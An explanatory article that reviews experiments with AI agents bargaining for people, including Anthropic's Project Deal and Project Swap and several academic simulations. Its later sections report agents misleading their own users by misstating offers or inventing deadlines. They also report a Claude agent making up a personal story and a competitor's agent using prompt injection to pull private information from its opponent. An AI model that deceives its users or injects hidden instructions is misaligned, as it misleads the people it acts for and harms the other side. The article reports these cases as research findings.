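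In June 2025, Jiaxin Pei, who co-wrote the original study, told Stanford HAI that people are not ready to hand their decisions to shopping agents and should "maybe just use it as an information search tool." Asked about trusting an AI to negotiate a car purchase, Pei answered "Not at all." Pei also wanted firms to be more open about their use of AI, possibly under new rules. A person who sees the price before paying will usually notice that it is $400 over budget or above the list price. But they may still accept the first affordable offer, especially if they hoped to avoid haggling. They could let the agent haggle and make the final decision themselves, provided that the payment software, and not only the prompt, requires their approval.

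## Later experiments with real goods and newer models

In December 2025, Anthropic held a market for second-hand goods in its San Francisco office, where agents bargained for 69 employees and closed deals without asking them. The company published the results as *Project Deal* in April 2026. Each employee started with $100 and later received a gift card for that amount, plus what they earned from sales and minus what they spent on purchases.

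Claude, Anthropic's language model, first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each person's answers went into their agent's instructions. The agents then traded on Slack, a workplace chat service, where software called on them in random order to list an item, make an offer or close a deal.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Employees met to exchange goods only for the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets, and they didn't learn which one until they had answered a survey about all four. Agents in that market closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

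The comparison between strong and weak agents comes from the two mixed markets, whose deals nobody carried out. The real goods still matter because people set the asking prices and spending limits expecting to honor them. In the Zhu study, by contrast, GPT-4o estimated the sellers' costs and a formula set the budgets.

Tests with real users also revealed failures that prices don't measure. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one the user already owned. Another, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, invented a story about moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a person chatting online. The story was harmless, but a seller agent that invented details about a used car could do a lot of harm.

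### Prices with a stronger agent

In the mixed markets, Opus users closed about two more deals each than Haiku users, a large gap given that the average person made between five and six deals per market. But the all-Opus market that counted had 186 deals, slightly fewer than the average of 196 across all four markets. The stronger agents may have taken deals from the weaker ones without increasing trade overall, in which case giving everyone Opus would not give everyone two more deals.

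Anthropic also compared the prices of the same items in different markets. Opus sold an item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and bought it for $2.45 less. Each difference is roughly an eighth of the mean price, $20.05.

Some of the advantage came from the opening price. Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku listed the same ruby at $40 and sold it for $35. One seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

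Zhu and colleagues also found that weaker agents got worse prices, but in their experiment the seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. In *Project Deal*, buyers and sellers stood to lose about the same amount from using a weaker agent.

The rules may explain the difference. In Anthropic's market, unlike in the Zhu simulation, either side's offer could become the sale price, and an agent could advertise for items to buy or switch to another trading partner. Used goods also have no official list price, so a buyer agent is freer to make a low first offer.

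Chance could also explain some of it. The reported p-values imply 95 percent confidence intervals of roughly $0.30 to $5.10 for the seller's gain and $0.50 to $4.40 for the buyer's. These intervals are too wide to show that the two effects are equal, or even to rule out a seller effect several times as large as the buyer's.

Anthropic randomly assigned models to people, but the agents chose their own trading partners. If Opus was better at finding good opportunities, the price gaps partly reflect its skill at searching rather than haggling. That skill would still benefit its users, but it isn't the one Zhu and colleagues tested. The same problem affects another comparison. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but the two groups of buyers probably bought different things, since the gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model.

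The participants were volunteers from one company who traded with each other using models from one developer. No merchant was trying to maximize profit, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive. The experiment is good evidence that an agent's quality can affect the deals real people get, but it is not a reliable way to estimate how much a shopper would lose to a professional seller.

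### Losses that users did not notice

Haiku users got worse deals but did not rate them as less fair. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, the average rating was 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals. Opus users rated their satisfaction about 0.2 points higher on another seven-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The rating scale could partly explain the fairness result. Anthropic describes the two ends of the scale as unfair to one party and unfair to the other. If those parties were the buyer and the seller, a Haiku user who overpaid for one item and sold another for too little would rate the two deals on opposite sides of 4. The ratings would then average about 4 even if the user had noticed both losses.

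The survey also asked people to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus results higher and 11 the Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time if people had no real preference. But a sample of 28 is so small that it would usually fail to show a preference for Opus even if two thirds of all users had one.

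Still, people could plausibly overlook a loss of a couple of dollars on a used book. These participants could at least compare four versions of their results, while an ordinary shopper sees only one price and has no way to know what a better agent would have paid.

### Instructions to bargain hard

In *Project Deal*, some employees asked their agents to be friendly, while others told them to make very low offers and concede little. The aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or on the price. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for that, the difference was about $1, which could easily be chance.

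This doesn't rule out a benefit from instructions. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more, but the implied confidence interval runs from about $3.40 less to $4.50 more, which includes a saving as large as the one from using Opus. People also chose their own instructions, whereas models were randomly assigned, so the result for instructions is less convincing than the result for models.

Anthropic tested instructions more thoroughly in a sequel, *Project Swap* (2026). Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched books and made deals with one another. The aim was for everyone to take home a book they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agent understood their taste.

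The agents' rankings agreed with their users' on 61 percent of pairs of books, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, but an agent could still easily negotiate well for the wrong book. The company found that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their users, and less because they traded badly.

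Anthropic then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again mattered more than the instructions. According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the *Financial Times*, agents told to be tough did slightly better. Some cooperative agents took books their users ranked lower so that every agent could get one. That suited a friendly book swap, but a buyer agent in the Zhu study that made a similar sacrifice would have failed its user.

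Other researchers have found larger effects from instructions. Liang and Xu cite work by Imas and colleagues, who kept the model fixed and found that differences between the people writing the prompts carried over into the results and grew. They also cite a competition in which 286 people wrote prompts for agents that went through 182,812 negotiations. Prompt strategy was a major factor in the results. *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an MIT Sloan article about that competition, reports that warmer agents did better, so its advice is almost the opposite of "be tough".

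These results are compatible, because whether the model or the prompt matters more depends on how much the tested models and prompts differ. Opus and Haiku were far apart in ability, while many of the employees' instructions concerned only tone. A competitor who spends days on a detailed strategy may get more from the prompt than an employee who asks the agent to negotiate hard or talk like a cowboy.

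Detailed strategies can also be hostile. According to 凤凰网, one agent in the competition tried to get private information from its opponent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a message to make another agent misbehave. Zhu and colleagues didn't give their seller agents such tactics, so their results don't show how well a buyer agent would resist them.

### Newer models in other bargaining games

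Simulations with newer models offer more evidence on the capability gap, but their agents often had different goals and information. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had six models from 2024 and 2025 play simple bargaining games. Liang and Xu simulated contracts between a supplier and a retailer. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied what changes when the user takes part.

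| Study | Agent's goal | What the agent knew | Main measure | Tests a capability gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | best price within a limit | list price and its own side's limit | discount and profit | yes |
| Anthropic, *Project Deal* | trade as the user asked | user's goods, tastes and prices | price of the same item, number of deals | yes |
| Anthropic, *Project Swap* | a book the user would enjoy | user's tastes, from a chat | user's own ranking of books | yes, but not on price |
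| Ríos and colleagues | highest payoff for its side | its own side's valuation | payoff | yes |
| Liang and Xu | highest profit for its side | profit formulas and odds; only the buyer knew the demand | share of the joint profit | yes, with a more complex deal |
| Pan and colleagues | best result for the user | user's preferences, from a prompt or a conversation | payoff with and without a user | no |

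Ríos and colleagues ran the buyer-and-seller game that most closely matches the Zhu experiment. The seller valued an item at 40 units of a made-up currency and the buyer valued it at 60, and neither knew the other's valuation. Each model played 120 games in each role. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to beat its opponents in both roles, while GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both.

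This supports the finding that some models consistently gain at others' expense, but weakens the idea of a single ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but a poor buyer. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini had similar scores on general tests, but GPT-4.1 bargained much better. In the Zhu study, bargaining skill closely followed general knowledge, but the score combined buying and selling, so it would not reveal a model that is good at only one.

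Ríos and colleagues also found that the newer models still relied heavily on the first offer. In 100 games in which a model played itself, they compared the seller's opening price with the final price, measuring each by where it fell between the buyer's and seller's valuations. The rank correlation was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sellers tended to open at round numbers, especially 50, whatever the item was worth to them.

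The researchers interpret the correlation as anchoring, a bias in which the first number has too much influence on a decision. But sensible bargaining can also produce a high correlation, because high opening offers lead to high prices if buyers accept many of them or usually win a similar concession. The preference for round numbers is better evidence of a flaw, because it means the seller is partly ignoring its own valuation. A merchant could exploit either pattern by opening high.

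The largest imbalance came from a different game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 units and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept an average of 83.35 units when proposing splits to GPT-4.1 mini. This shows a weak model accepting a bad split, but the game had no market price for comparison, and a shopper can usually refuse a purchase without losing everything.

### Capability and the maker of the model

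In Liang and Xu's simulation, a retailer and a supplier had to agree on both a quantity of goods and a total payment, and only the retailer knew how strong demand was. A good contract could increase their joint profit, so one side could gain without the other losing. Delay reduced the deal's value. The researchers compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with a mathematical benchmark of how fully rational negotiators would behave.

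Stronger models created more joint profit. Before subtracting the cost of delay, the top models achieved 98.9 percent of the possible total and the weakest tier achieved 91.0 percent. The weakest tier also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle tier and none for the top models.

Accepting those bad contracts is similar to exceeding a budget, as agents did in the Zhu study, but it isn't quite the same failure. Liang and Xu's agents had to work out from a formula whether a contract was profitable, so some of the weak models' failures may have been arithmetic mistakes. The top models did better, which is encouraging, but this doesn't show that they would respect a spending limit.

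Capability predicted less reliably which side got the larger share. When two copies of the same model bargained, the buyer got an average of 40 percent of the joint profit with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's most capable model was the weakest seller against other companies' models, keeping 27 percent of the joint profit.

Within one company's models, the stronger one still tended to win. When GPT-5.2 was the seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 percent and a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2 percent, only 2.7 points less. But across such pairings, swapping the buyer and seller models shifted the split by roughly 17 points. If that figure held for these two models, the weaker one would get about 14 points less than the stronger one as a seller, and the seller's model would matter more than the buyer's, as it did for Zhu and colleagues.

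Each agent's prompt included a number for how patient it should be, meaning how much it should value a deal now over one later. This number accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the split that the design could explain. However, each agent also knew the other's number. A real merchant's agent wouldn't see how patient a shopper's agent was, so a shopper might gain much less by changing the number.

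### When the user takes part

Zhu and colleagues' agents never consulted their users, and neither did Anthropic's in *Project Deal*. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic is now considering how often an agent should check back with its user during a negotiation. Pan and colleagues tested the effect of checking back in 11,200 negotiations, using eight models and seven games that included sales of a car and a bicycle.

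In half of the main comparison, the agent had the user's preferences in its prompt and worked alone. In the other half, it had to learn them by talking to a user, could ask questions during the negotiation, and needed the user's consent to close the deal. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user. Agents negotiating with each other always ran on the same model, so the experiment did not test whether a stronger agent beats a weaker one.

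When a user was present, the payoff for the user's side rose by an average of 13.7 percent. The gain was 12.4 percent for the bicycle but only 1.4 percent for the car, and it was not significant in two games where the players had to divide several kinds of goods. Users helped by giving useful information. The gain disappeared when the user sent only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you", and it was about half as large, at 7.0 percent, when the user took part in the opening conversation and then stayed neutral.

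An agent with the limit in its prompt knows from the start what it may concede, whereas an agent with a user has to ask, and the user can veto a deal. The higher payoffs could therefore come from how the agent learns the limit, from the veto or from the user's advice. The cause may not matter much to a shopper, but a simulated user who always answers is probably more helpful than a busy real one.

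Contact with a user also made the agents less honest. In 14.3 percent of games, they misled or pressured their own users, for example by reporting an offer of $52 when the real one was $48, or by inventing a deadline. The rate of similar behavior toward the other side roughly doubled. Pan and colleagues used a language model to identify these cases, so the exact rates depend on its judgment. The misbehavior did not correlate with payoffs, and it continued even when the user sent only neutral messages.

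This complicates letting an agent haggle while its user makes the final decision, because the user may be relying on false information from the agent. A payment screen that takes the price directly from the merchant's offer would expose a false price, but it wouldn't reveal that the agent had invented the deadline.
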